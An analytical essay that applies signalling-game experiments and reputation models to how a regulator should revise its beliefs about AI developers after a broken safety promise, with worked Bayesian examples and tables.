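In *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990) tested how people choose between equilibria. They ran 13 sessions with students from three US universities and technical staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In each round, six participants formed three anonymous pairs, each with a sender and a receiver. The sender learned which of two equally likely types they had been assigned and chose one of three messages. The receiver saw the message and chose one of three actions. Most groups played each game for ten rounds with changing partners, and participants earned about $20 on average.

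Six of the games had two equilibria, only one of which passed a particular test. The table shows how often pairs played each equilibrium in rounds six to ten.

| Test that separates the equilibria | Equilibrium that passes | Equilibrium that fails | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity | 37% | 32% | 31% |
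| NWBR | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Stability | 56% | 6% | 38% |

Universal divinity, a stricter form of divinity that closely resembles D1, gives all the probability to the types most likely to make the move. Stability, the most demanding of the six, requires an equilibrium to survive every pattern of small slips.

The intuitive criterion predicted play well in the game that tested it. One group played that game for 20 rounds, and every pair reached the intuitive outcome in the last ten. The results give much less support to the reasoning that separates version 2 from version 3, since participants in the divinity game chose the universally divine equilibrium only slightly more often than its rival. They did not consistently follow the milder tests in that game either. Both equilibria satisfy the intuitive criterion, because an equilibrium that passes a strict test also passes the milder ones, but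 pairs played one or the other only 53% of the time.

Most departures from equilibrium came from senders. In equilibrium, both types send the same message in these six games, but they often sent different ones, usually choosing the equilibrium message that paid their own type better. In the game for the intuitive criterion, 90% of one type sent the message that passes the test, compared with 50% of the other. If developers behave similarly, their conduct will often be stronger evidence of their type than a pooling equilibrium implies.

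A 1992 experiment by Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt showed how much the early rounds matter. *シグナリング・ゲーム実験における均衡と均衡化* (末廣 [Suehiro], 2007), a Japanese review of signalling experiments, describes their two most important games. Both follow Spence's model. Two-thirds of workers have high ability, each worker decides whether to get an education, and an employer who sees only that choice assigns the worker a managerial or routine job. Both games have one equilibrium in which every worker gets an education and another in which nobody does, and only the first passes the intuitive criterion.

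Participants in the first game soon settled on education for everyone, but in the second they settled on no education, the equilibrium that fails the test. The difference began with how workers played before they knew what employers would do. In the second game, a high-ability worker with an education earned 190 in the managerial job but only 10 in the routine one. In the first six rounds, 61% of high-ability workers avoided that risk by skipping education, while 52% of low-ability workers got an education. Employers responded by giving the managerial job to 85% of the workers without an education, and low-ability workers then began to skip education too. By the last six rounds, in more than two-thirds of all pairs, the worker had no education and the employer offered the managerial job.

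Brandts and Holt concluded that a theory of which equilibrium people reach should start from how they adjust their behaviour. Their follow-up, *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (1993), found that changing the payoffs could alter the adjustment even when the set of equilibria stayed the same. Anderson and Camerer re-examined the data in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Sender-Receiver Signaling Games* (2000) and found that Brandts and Holt's account correctly predicted which way players switched, but not how quickly.

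*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* studies firms that know more about their prospects than investors do, and it gives the undefeated approach some indirect support. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion was often a poor predictor when another equilibrium was better for the participants. But the outcome seemed to depend on how much a valuable firm could earn by successfully revealing its type, a pattern closer to forward induction. In a different setting, *Forward induction and the excess capacity puzzle* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2003) found that established firms tended to keep their market where forward induction suggested they would not.

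Suehiro defends the intuitive criterion against Brandts and Holt's result. The criterion concerns an equilibrium that people already take for granted, in which the receiver has never seen the unexpected move and can only reason about it. But the employers in the second game had often seen that move, which was a worker getting an education. In the first six rounds, 11 of the 31 workers who got an education had low ability. In the last six, 9 of 16 did. By then, an employer who thought an educated worker probably had low ability could have been relying on experience.

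This defence is sound, but it limits how useful the criterion is to a regulator. Observers of AI companies have already seen developers miss deadlines, rewrite policies and dispute what they promised. Their beliefs after the next breach will probably depend more on those cases than on working out who could have gained.

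## When the breach shows that the model was wrong

In the methods so far, the regulator takes its model of developers as given and infers which type committed the breach. Bonanno says that Kreps and Wilson meant consistency to capture "minimal" belief revision, in which a surprised player changes its beliefs as little as possible. A regulator that reasons this way treats the breach as a slip and expects developers to keep their promises again. But if it had been certain that careful developers never break promises, it may have been wrong about them, and the breach may then count more against its model than against the developer.

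### Two theories of what a promise means

Suppose the regulator has two theories of how developers treat their promises. Under Theory 1, promises are binding, so careful developers never break them and opportunists break them with probability 0.02. Under Theory 2, promises are plans that developers revise under pressure, so careful developers break them with probability 0.5 and opportunists with probability 0.6. The regulator gives Theory 1 a weight of 0.9 and Theory 2 a weight of 0.1. Under both theories, the developer is careful with probability 0.7.

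The developer then breaks its promise. Each cell is the weight of a theory times the probability of a type times that type's breach rate.

| | Careful | Opportunistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (promises bind) | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
| Theory 2 (promises are plans) | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.035 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.018 | 0.053 |

A regulator that keeps Theory 1 uses only the first row, and its probability that the developer is careful falls to 0. If it switches to Theory 2, it uses only the second row and gets 0.035/0.053, or 0.66. Full Bayesian averaging uses the whole table and gives 0.035/0.0584, or just under 0.60. The regulator's threshold is 0.6, so it restricts the developer under Theory 1 and does not restrict it under Theory 2. With averaging, it is nearly indifferent, with an expected loss of 2.40 either way.

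Averaging also lets the regulator update the weights of the theories, which sequential equilibrium does not allow. A breach had probability 0.53 under Theory 2 and 0.006 under Theory 1, so the weight of Theory 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.053/0.0584, or 0.91. The regulator should now expect another developer in the same position to break its promise with probability 0.48, up from 0.06, although its opinion of that developer's aims stays at 0.7.

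If opportunists never broke promises under Theory 1 either, the first row would contain only zeros. Averaging would then give 0.66, however small the weight of Theory 2 was. So a regulator never has to divide zero by zero if it gives any weight to a theory that allows for breaches.

### Testing a theory and replacing it

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes someone who acts on one theory at a time and drops it when something too improbable happens. The rule has four steps:

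1. Before any news arrives, use the theory with the greatest weight.
2. When an event occurs, find its probability under that theory. If this is above a fixed threshold, keep the theory and update by Bayes' rule.
3. Otherwise, multiply the weight of each theory by the probability it gave to the event, and adopt the theory with the largest product.
4. Update by Bayes' rule within the adopted theory.

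Suppose the rejection threshold is 0.01. The regulator starts with Theory 1, which gave the breach a probability of 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, so the theory fails the test. The regulator then compares the row totals in the table, which are the products for the two theories. The total is 0.0054 for Theory 1 and 0.053 for Theory 2, so the regulator adopts Theory 2 and puts the probability that the developer is careful at 0.66.

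A rejected theory can be selected again in the third step if its initial weight was large enough. The next table shows the results for different initial weights of Theory 2.

| Weight of Theory 2 | Keep Theory 1 | Hypothesis test | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

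Under the hypothesis test, the regulator's belief jumps from 0 to 0.66 when the weight of Theory 2 passes about 0.011. The result is just as sensitive to the rejection threshold. If opportunists broke 4% of their promises under Theory 1 instead of 2%, the breach would have had a probability of 0.012, so Theory 1 would pass the test and the belief would be 0 instead of 0.66. Under averaging, the belief would fall only from 0.60 to 0.55.

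Ortoleva offers the rule mainly as a description of how people react to shocks. Ortoleva suggests that someone might rely on one theory because working out every theory's predictions takes effort, people like simple accounts, and complicated mixtures can fit past data too closely and predict badly. The third step must pick a single theory, because if ties were allowed, the rule would fit any pattern of beliefs and so predict nothing.

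Experiments support part of the description. In *Weighting Models*, Aina and Schneider (2025) found that people most commonly updated by giving full weight to the model that best fitted the data. This rule is cruder than the hypothesis test because it ignores how plausible the model was beforehand. A regulator who followed it would switch to Theory 2 even after initially giving that theory a weight of one in a million.

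Switching theories violates Bayes' rule, and in principle someone could profit from the inconsistency. Before the breach, a regulator using Theory 1 would give away a ticket that pays 1 if the developer is careful and breaks its promise, because it thinks the ticket is worthless. After a breach, the regulator would switch theories and pay 0.66 to get the ticket back. A trader could take the ticket and also sell the regulator a bet that pays 0.66 if there is a breach, at the price Theory 1 implies, 0.66 × 0.006. The trader would make about 0.004 whether or not there is a breach, because selling back the ticket would cover the payout on the bet. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2012) shows that such sure losses are small for anyone who rarely changes models. Adopting the wrong theory is a greater risk for the regulator.

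Averaging isn't guaranteed to do better, because the true explanation may not be on the regulator's list. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) shows that non-Bayesian updating can outperform Bayes' rule when the model is wrong. But this result doesn't favour the hypothesis test in particular, and a regulator with two theories whose predictions are easy to calculate has little reason to discard one.

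### Which theories and histories to fall back on

In a signalling game, the competing theories are about the sender's strategy. Sun (2019), in *Hypothesis testing equilibrium in signalling games*, builds the hypothesis test into the definition of equilibrium. If only messages with probability zero make the receiver change theories, the resulting equilibria are a subset of the sequential equilibria. Sun (2016), an earlier version, adds that these equilibria all pass the intuitive criterion. If messages with low but positive probability can also trigger a change, the result may not be a sequential equilibrium, because the receiver then departs from Bayes' rule even where it applies.

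Dominiak and Lee (2022) also apply hypothesis tests to these games in *Testing Rational Hypotheses in Signaling Games*, emphasizing rational hypotheses. Some limit on the hypotheses is necessary, because a regulator free to adopt any theory after a breach could again reach any belief. One reasonable limit is to admit only theories in which each type of developer does what is best for it, given a shared expectation of how the regulator will respond. If an early release gains a careful developer 1 and an opportunist 3, as before, an opportunist would certainly break its promise whenever a careful developer was willing to. Careful developers therefore don't break promises more often than opportunists in any admissible theory, so a breach can't raise the regulator's belief that the developer is careful above 0.7.

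Another approach replaces probabilities with a ranking. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, draws on a theory of belief revision named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. The player ranks every possible history of the game by plausibility, with ties allowed. Adding an action to a history never makes it more plausible, and at every decision at least one action leaves the history's plausibility unchanged. The equilibrium strategies use exactly the actions that preserve plausibility. After a surprise, the player believes that the true history is among the most plausible ones that fit it.

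If the regulator expects every developer to keep its promise, the two histories with a kept promise share the top rank. The regulator must also rank "careful and broke it" against "opportunistic and broke it". After a breach, its probability that the developer is careful is 0 if it finds the opportunist's breach more plausible, and 1 if it finds the careful developer's breach more plausible. If the two tie, both types remain possible, but the ranking doesn't determine their probabilities.

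A ranking works best when the differences in plausibility are very large. In the two-theory example, the most probable route to a breach is a careful developer under Theory 2 (0.035), followed by an opportunist under Theory 2 (0.018). Ranking these strictly would make the regulator certain that the developer was careful, even though the odds are only about 2 to 1, so the regulator should treat them as tied. Ranking possible breaches before any occur is still useful for a regulator that doesn't trust its own numbers, because it shows which explanation the regulator would turn to first.

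### Responses that hold up under every belief

A regulator may not need to choose a theory if the same response is best under all of them. Milchtaich's agnostic requirement, that a strategy hold up under every consistent belief, rests on this idea. A principle of parsimony makes the requirement easier to check by limiting the player to explanations that assume no more departures from the expected strategies than the surprise requires. Milchtaich proves that every consistent belief is a mixture of the beliefs these explanations produce, so a response that is best under each of those beliefs is best under every mixture. After a breach in the one-developer game, the regulator therefore has to check only two beliefs, "certainly careful" and "certainly opportunistic".

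The requirement can sharpen a prediction as well as remove one. In one of Milchtaich's examples, a seller knows which of two boxes contains a dollar, and only the buyer may open a box. Any price from 0 to 50 cents can be an ordinary equilibrium, because the buyer may refuse any price other than the expected one, believing that an unexpected price proves the money is in the blue box. But if the money is in the yellow box, a buyer who refuses a price of 40 cents and opens the blue box gets nothing, whereas paying would have left 60 cents. The refusal isn't safe under every belief, so the seller can safely raise any price below 50 cents. Above 50 cents, the buyer does better to refuse and toss a coin, so only a price of 50 cents survives.

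Neither response to a breach meets the requirement in the running example, but the regulator can apply a milder test by checking whether the same response is best under both of its theories. The probability of "careful" is 0 under one theory and 0.66 under the other, so with a threshold of 0.6, the best response differs between them. If the loss from sparing an opportunist were 8 instead of 6, the threshold would be 8/12, or about 0.67. Restriction would then be best under both theories, and the regulator could act without deciding which was true.

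The weakness of this approach is that it may give no answer, and a regulator facing a breach still has to respond.

### What experience could teach

Regulators might be able to learn from experience who breaks promises, instead of comparing theories, but they have nothing to learn from if nobody breaks one. Fudenberg and Levine studied this problem using self-confirming equilibrium. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine explain in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1999) that players in such an equilibrium correctly forecast everything that actually happens, but may be wrong about how others would respond to a move that nobody makes.

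Suppose every developer keeps its promise because it expects the regulator to restrict it after a breach, but the regulator would actually keep its belief at 0.7 and do nothing. Sequential equilibrium excludes this outcome because the developers are wrong about the regulator. Yet it could last for years, because developers that never break their promises don't discover the mistake. A long period without breaches therefore shows very little about what either side would do after one.

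Dekel and colleagues then let players use what they know about one another's payoffs, but only until someone makes an unexpected move. After that, the others suspect they were wrong about that player's payoffs. This is another reason to be cautious about D1, because an unexpected breach casts doubt on the payoffs that D1 takes as fixed.

Learning becomes possible if some players experiment. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) begins with a small example. A sender is of high or low type with equal probability and may enter or stay out. A sender who stays out gets 0. If the receiver welcomes an entrant, a high type gets 2 and a low type gets 1. Otherwise, a high type gets −2 and a low type gets −3. The receiver wants to welcome an entrant if the probability that it is a high type is above one third. In one equilibrium, both types stay out because the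 receiver would assume that any entrant is a low type.

Impatient senders who expect a poor reception never enter, so they never learn how they would be received. Patient senders try entering because a good reception would benefit them in every later round. The high type always gets 1 more from entering than the low type, so it keeps trying at least as long. The receiver eventually sees enough high types enter to start welcoming entrants, and the equilibrium in which both types stay out breaks down. With one set of starting beliefs, this happens if senders value the next round at 92% or more of the present one.

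The general result uses the same comparison. If one type would strictly gain from a move whenever another type would be willing to make it, the first type experiments with the move at least as often. Most receivers with enough experience then never lower the odds of the first type relative to the second when they see the move. The opportunist gains 3 from an early release and the other type gains 1, so the regulator would learn from experience to put the probability of the other type at no more than 0.7 after a breach. Divinity allows the same range of beliefs, but here the range comes from what developers have actually done.

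This requires a great many similar encounters in Fudenberg and He's model. Senders and receivers come from large populations, meet strangers at random, live a long time and expect others to keep behaving the same way. In the small example, the receiver also learns after each round what each type did.

Frontier AI developers meet almost none of these conditions. There are only a few, everyone knows their names, and each expects a breach to affect how others treat it later. Models and laws change between releases, and a regulator may never learn whether a developer was careful. If the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments each faced one comparable promise a year and broke 5% of them, there would be one breach a year to learn from. Fudenberg and He extend their main result to cases where some people can see records of others' encounters. That helps, because breaches by AI developers tend to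 become public, but it doesn't increase the number of breaches.

### A working rule

Because the regulator has so little experience to rely on, it should write down at least two theories before a promise comes due, give each a weight, and estimate how often each type would take each possible action. None of these numbers should be zero. After a breach, it can report the average across the theories along with the result under each one. In the example, it would report a belief of 0.60, a range from 0 to 0.66, and a threshold of 0.6, so readers can see that the decision depends on the theory.

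The ban on zeros can greatly affect the result. Suppose that under Theory 1 careful developers break one promise in a hundred instead of none. The belief under Theory 1 alone is then 0.007/0.013, or 0.54, instead of 0, and the average rises to 0.64, which is enough to change the regulator's decision. Few people could say with any confidence whether the true rate is 0 or 1%. The rule's main weakness is that, although it always produces an answer, the answer can depend on guesses about very rare events. The range shows this dependence but does not remove it.

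Recording the estimates also has drawbacks. If a regulator publishes its view that careful developers often break promises, developers will expect a mild response and break more of them. The regulator can avoid this by having a court or an auditor hold the record until after the event. A regulator that wants to avoid a decision can also use a range of estimates as an excuse for delay, so it should settle in advance what it will do if the theories disagree.

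Some events will still be missing from the list. A standard proposal is reverse Bayesianism, which adds the new possibility and keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones. If a surprise led the regulator to give a third theory a probability of 0.2, Theories 1 and 2 would go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.72 and 0.08. Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann found that participants in an experiment did not systematically depart from this rule when the new situation still contained elements of the old one, but the results differed when the whole regime might have changed. That seems sensible, because a change of regime is a reason to doubt the old ratios.

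### When a new theory is an excuse

Changing theories can also protect a developer from blame it deserves. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, explains how people keep a belief despite contrary evidence by rejecting an auxiliary assumption instead. Here, they would keep believing that the developer is careful and give up the assumption that careful developers keep their promises. Gershman argues that this can be rational, so giving up the assumption doesn't show that someone is biased.

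A new theory is suspect if it appeared only after the breach. Suppose a supporter of the developer proposes that, in these circumstances, every careful developer would have released early but only half of opportunists would have. Under this theory, the breach raises the probability that the developer is careful from 0.70 to 0.82. The breach also has a probability of 0.85 under this theory, compared with 0.53 under Theory 2, so a hypothesis test that gave both theories the same weight would select the new one. But people can construct a theory like this for nearly any breach, so a theory designed to fit one event should get very little weight.

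The conduct of other developers is a better test. If five of them had already kept similar promises under similar pressure, the weight of Theory 2 would have fallen from 0.1 to about 0.003 before the breach, because each kept promise is about twice as probable under Theory 1. The hypothesis test would then return to Theory 1 and give a belief of 0, while averaging would give 0.12. A regulator that still explained the breach by saying promises are only plans would be ignoring the five developers that treated theirs as binding.

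An observer who adopts Theory 2 must apply it to developers they dislike as well as to those they favour. And if careful developers break half of their promises under pressure, this developer's next promise is a poor guide to what it will do. The developer's supporters can't use Theory 2 to excuse the breach and then ask the regulator to rely on a new promise as though Theory 1 were true.

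## Updating over a series of commitments

A regulator that deals with a developer for years could apply Bayes' rule after each promise is kept or broken, as it would for a single breach, but the developer knows that the regulator is tracking its record. An opportunistic developer may therefore keep a promise only because a good record will be useful later. In game theory, a player's reputation is what others believe about its type after seeing its past conduct. Reputation models account for this incentive by solving for conduct and beliefs together.

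### A chain store that fights its rivals

The standard models grew out of a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival enters, the store can start a price war, which costs both of them money, or share the market. The store has no reason to fight the last entrant, because there are no later ones to scare off. The last rival will therefore enter whatever happened before, so the store has no reason to fight the second-last either, and the same reasoning works back to the first town. It follows that every rival enters and the store never fights, even though fighting the early entrants seems sensible because it might scare off later ones.

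Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by making the rivals slightly unsure of the store's payoffs. In their model, an ordinary store gets 0 if it shares a market, −1 if it fights, and more than 1 if the rival stays out. A rival gets 0 if it stays out, *b* if the store shares and *b* − 1 if the store fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. But the rivals know the store might instead be "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share.

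In the worked case, *b* is 1/2 and rivals initially give the store a 0.1 probability of being strong. While more than four rivals remain, even a weak store would fight any entrant, so rivals stay out. The first to enter is the third from last. A weak store fights it with probability 1/3, and if the store fights, the probability that it is strong rises from 0.1 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3), or 0.25. If the store shares, that probability falls to 0. A weak store always shares with the last entrant. Even if the initial probability that the store is strong is only 0.001, rivals still stay out while more than ten remain.

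For an AI developer, fighting corresponds to keeping a promise against its short-term interest, and sharing corresponds to breaking it. An opportunist can therefore behave exactly like a developer that always keeps its word, until few promises remain. The developer's expectations determine what counts as few. A developer that thought its next model would permanently settle the competition would be in the position of the store facing its last entrant, and its record would be a poor guide to what it did next.

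Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that the store can gain by fighting even when every rival knows it is weak, if each is unsure whether the others know. Similarly, a developer may go on keeping its promises after every observer has privately concluded that it is an opportunist.

### Why one breach ends the reputation

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), the rivals are instead unsure whether the store weighs its options or follows a fixed rule. Any store that weighs its options loses money by fighting, though some lose more than others. But there is a small chance that the store is a commitment type, which always fights or always shares, whatever its incentives. Milgrom and Roberts found that a store willing to fight when a given number of markets remain would also fight when more remain. A reputation is worth more to a store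 that can use it for longer and discounts the future less.

The first time the store shares a market, the rivals learn for certain that it isn't the type that always fights. Selten's argument then applies, so the store never fights again and every later rival enters.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the rivals also drop their belief that the store is strong to 0 when it shares. This follows from Bayes' rule if a weak store was fighting only some of the time. But if the rivals were sure that even a weak store would fight, sharing had probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not determine the belief. Kreps and Wilson chose 0 for this case and call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". In their worked case, early in the game, any belief below 1/16 would also deter a weak store from sharing. The strategies would still form an equilibrium if a store that had shared later fought and the rivals regained some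 of their belief that it was strong.

Sequential equilibrium also allowed a result that Kreps and Wilson thought was not sensible. With two rivals left and a probability of 2/3 that the store is strong, both types of store might share with the first rival because the second would take fighting as a sign of weakness. To exclude this, they added the condition that fighting must never lower the rivals' belief that the store is strong. Except for some borderline starting beliefs, this leaves only one pattern of play.

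The permanent zero in Milgrom and Roberts' model comes from the assumption that one type never breaks its rule. In the running example, opportunists again break half of their promises, and the regulator starts with a probability of 0.7 that the developer is careful. If careful developers never break a promise, they are a commitment type.

| Share of promises that careful developers break | Probability of "careful" after one breach | Kept promises needed to return to 0.7 |
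|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 9 |
| None | 0 | No number is enough |

A regulator that says it could never trust a developer again after one breach is therefore claiming that no careful developer would ever commit the same breach, which is rarely realistic. Recovery looks too easy in the last column because the calculation has opportunists still breaking half their promises. An opportunist that wanted its reputation back would keep more of them, so each kept promise would be weaker evidence that the developer is careful.

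### How many times an observer can doubt

Chain-store models have a last rival, whereas a developer may expect to keep making promises indefinitely. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) studied one player who stays in the game and meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but sees everything that happened before. Their result depends on counting the occasions on which the opponents can be sceptical.

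Let μ be an observer's probability that the developer is a commitment type, and let π be its overall probability that the developer will keep the next promise, whatever its type. A commitment type keeps the promise for certain. If the developer does keep it, Bayes' rule gives

new μ = (μ × 1)/π.

Whenever π was below some level η, the division raises μ by a factor of more than 1/η. Kept promises never lower μ, and μ can't exceed 1. If the developer always keeps its word, the number of times *K* that the observer can have put π below η must therefore satisfy

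μ₀/η^*K* ≤ 1, or *K* ≤ ln μ₀/ln η,

where μ₀ is the starting belief. With μ₀ = 0.05 and η = 0.8, the limit is 13.4, so an observer can give a kept promise a probability below 0.8 at most 13 times. With η = 0.5 the limit is 4. These occasions don't have to come first. The observer could trust the developer for years, become doubtful when the stakes rise, and use up some of the 13 then.

*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) uses an example of a firm and its customers to show what this is worth to a patient player. Here the firm becomes a developer, and the customer becomes a rival that may rely on the developer's promise by holding back its own model. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first and the rival's second.

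| | Rival relies on the promise | Rival doesn't rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps it | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer breaks it | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, the developer does better by breaking the promise whatever the rival does, so the rival doesn't rely on it and each gets a payoff of 1. The rival would rely on the promise if it thought the probability of the developer keeping it was above 0.5. Suppose the rival starts with a 0.05 probability that the developer is the commitment type, which always keeps its promises. If it then sees every promise kept, it can fail to rely on the developer at most four times. After that, the developer gets 2 each time.

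Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, states the general guarantee. If δ is the value of the next round relative to this one, and the rival withholds its trust at most *K* times, the developer's average payoff in equilibrium is at least δ^*K* times its payoff when trusted, plus (1 − δ^*K*) times its worst payoff from keeping its word. In the example this is 2δ⁴, or 1.92 when δ is 0.99 and 1.31 when δ is 0.9. A more cautious rival that needed a probability of 0.8 before trusting the developer could withhold its trust up to 13 times. The guarantee would then be 1.76 when δ is 0.99 but only 0.51 when δ is 0.9, which is less than the developer could get by breaking every promise (at least 1).

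The guarantee is strong for a restaurant that serves meals every day. An AI developer makes perhaps one or two important releases a year, and much can change between them, so its δ is lower. For such a developer, the theory doesn't show that an honest record will be worth what the developer gives up to keep it.

### What a good record leaves open

A long record of kept promises should convince observers that the developer will keep the next one under similar conditions. As Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 9*, the record need not convince them that the developer is a commitment type, because an ordinary developer might also keep its promises for the sake of its reputation.

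The rival in the example cares only about the developer's conduct, but a regulator also cares about the developer's aims, which affect many decisions that no promise covers. Wolitzky describes the economist Harry Pei's work on this kind of problem, using the example of diners who want a cook who is both talented and hard-working. Working hard every night shows that the cook will work hard tomorrow, but it doesn't always show talent. Pei found that building a reputation in such cases reliably benefits the cook under certain conditions, one of which is that hard work comes more easily to talented cooks.

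The opponents in Levine and Fudenberg's model also play only once, whereas a regulator stays for years and can worry about the consequences of trusting the developer. It might suspect that the developer keeps its promises only while inspectors are present. No record built up under inspection can disprove this. Wolitzky explains that the guarantee can fail for this reason even when the developer is much more patient than its audience. The regulator could test its suspicion by relaxing inspections for one minor commitment and checking afterwards what the developer did.

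### Reputations that fade

The counting argument assumes that observers see whether the developer kept each promise. Often they see only an imperfect sign, such as an outside reviewer's report. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) showed that in this case an ordinary player can't keep a reputation for costly good conduct forever, because observers eventually learn the player's type.

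Suppose a reviewer gives a clean report 90% of the time when the developer has kept its promise and 60% of the time when it hasn't. Observers think that an ordinary developer breaks half of its promises. If they are 99% sure that the developer is a commitment type, one bad report lowers their confidence only to 97.5%. If they were 50% sure, the same report would lower it to 29%. A developer with an excellent reputation can therefore break a promise with little damage to that reputation, since observers will attribute the bad report to chance. But if the developer does break half of its promises, observers' confidence will fall from 99% to 60% after roughly 45 reports.

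Cripps and colleagues' result is compatible with Levine and Fudenberg's because it describes what happens much later. Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee concerns the developer's average payoff from the start, which depends mostly on the early rounds if the developer discounts the future at all. A version of the guarantee also holds with imperfect observation. If observers could see each act perfectly, a reputation could last, because a single lapse would reveal the developer's type.

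Few AI developers will have 45 comparable promises to keep, so the lesson for a regulator is mainly about the early stage. Developers with the best reputations lose the least from a small lapse. A regulator with limited staff will be tempted to inspect them less because of their record, which would reduce that loss further.

### Developers that change

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs some process that keeps renewing the uncertainty about types. For a company, the obvious one is a change of control. Suppose that the people who control a developer change with probability 0.1 each year, and that new leaders are careful with probability 0.7. Without other evidence, the regulator's belief moves each year from *p* to

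0.9*p* + 0.1 × 0.7.

If a breach takes the regulator's belief to 0, the belief recovers to 0.07 after one year, 0.29 after five and 0.46 after ten. With time alone, it would take 19 years to rise above the threshold of 0.6. But once the belief is above zero, good conduct can raise it again. If careful developers never break promises and opportunists break half of theirs, two kept promises would raise the belief from 0.29 to 0.62.

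Good reputations fade in the same way. A belief of 0.95 falls to 0.85 after five years without evidence. This fading can help sustain good conduct, because a developer that must keep renewing its reputation has a continuing reason to behave well. Wolitzky describes a model by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which a small, constant chance of a new type extends the payoff guarantee to every later point in the relationship.

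The figure of 0.29 is an average for a regulator that can't see who is in charge. With probability 0.59, nobody new has taken over and the belief should still be 0. If someone new has taken over, it should be 0.7. Changes at the top of AI companies usually make the news, so a regulator can generally tell which of these two values to use instead of the average.

Evidence from other industries suggests that recovery is possible but can be slow. Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* uses recalls and the share-price reactions to them to estimate a model in which a recall signals low effort. In the model, a recall lowers the firm's prices and value, and both then rise steadily until the next defect. Reputation accounts for an estimated 8.3% of a firm's value. Nichols and Fournier's *Recovering from a bad reputation* (1999) found that the poor reputation of American cars in the early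 1980s persisted. Car buyers get far more evidence than observers of AI developers, because millions of people drive cars every day.

The kind of news observers receive also affects whether a developer will try to rebuild its reputation. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) models a firm whose quality depends on its past investments. The firm's incentive to invest is greatest when its reputation is low if customers learn mainly from good news, and when its reputation is high if they learn mainly from bad news. News about safety promises is mostly bad, because people report breaches but rarely report kept promises. A developer with a poor reputation may therefore see little point in improving. An audit that can publicly confirm good work would give it more reason to try.

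### Short memories

Observers may also forget. Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which each new observer sees only a limited stretch of a player's record and decides how far to trust the player. The player gains more by betraying a more trusting observer. In equilibrium, trust depends only on the time since the last betrayal and grows gradually. Once the last betrayal is too old for anyone to see, the player always betrays the next observer, and the cycle begins again.

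A regulator that judged developers by their last three commitments could create this cycle. A developer that had kept all three would look safest just when it had the most to gain from a breach. The regulator can avoid this by keeping the whole record, including old versions of policies that companies have taken off their websites. Old entries should count for less because the developer may have changed, as in the calculation above, not because someone deleted them.

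### Good conduct that looks bad

Concern for reputation usually encourages good behaviour, but it can discourage it when the right action looks like the wrong one. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model a relationship in which a long-run player's wish to look good now destroys all the benefit of the relationship. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 10*, calls such behaviour "pandering".

Something similar could happen with a promise to hold back a model. Suppose careful developers would break it only in an emergency, such as a dangerous flaw in the old model, and such emergencies arise for one promise in ten. Opportunists break half of their promises for profit. A regulator that can't see the emergency lowers its belief that the developer is careful to 0.32 after any breach and restricts the developer. If careful developers fear this enough, they will leave the dangerous model running.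 Every remaining breach will then come from an opportunist, so the regulator's belief after a breach will fall to 0, and careful developers will have even more reason to keep the promise in the next emergency.

The regulator would see a record of kept promises and might conclude that its strictness was working. Ely and Välimäki also show that the parties can avoid such losses when they all have long-run objectives. A regulator that expects to deal with a developer for years has time to investigate a suspicious release before drawing a conclusion. A priced escape clause would also help, because a developer could use it without seeming to break its word.

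### Many small promises and one large one

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. The other person can show reliability only through actions, and so benefits from being reliable for a time. In some situations, that person can then gain by betraying the trust they have earned.

A developer's record on small promises is a poor guide to whether it will keep a large one. Under the payoffs that produced the breach rates of 0.1 and 0.5, an opportunist keeps a promise if it would gain less than 5 by breaking it, and a careful developer keeps one if the gain would be less than 9. Suppose ten promises come due, and the developer would gain only 1 by breaking any of them. Both types keep all ten, so the likelihood ratio is 1 each time and the regulator's probability that the developer is careful stays at 0.7.

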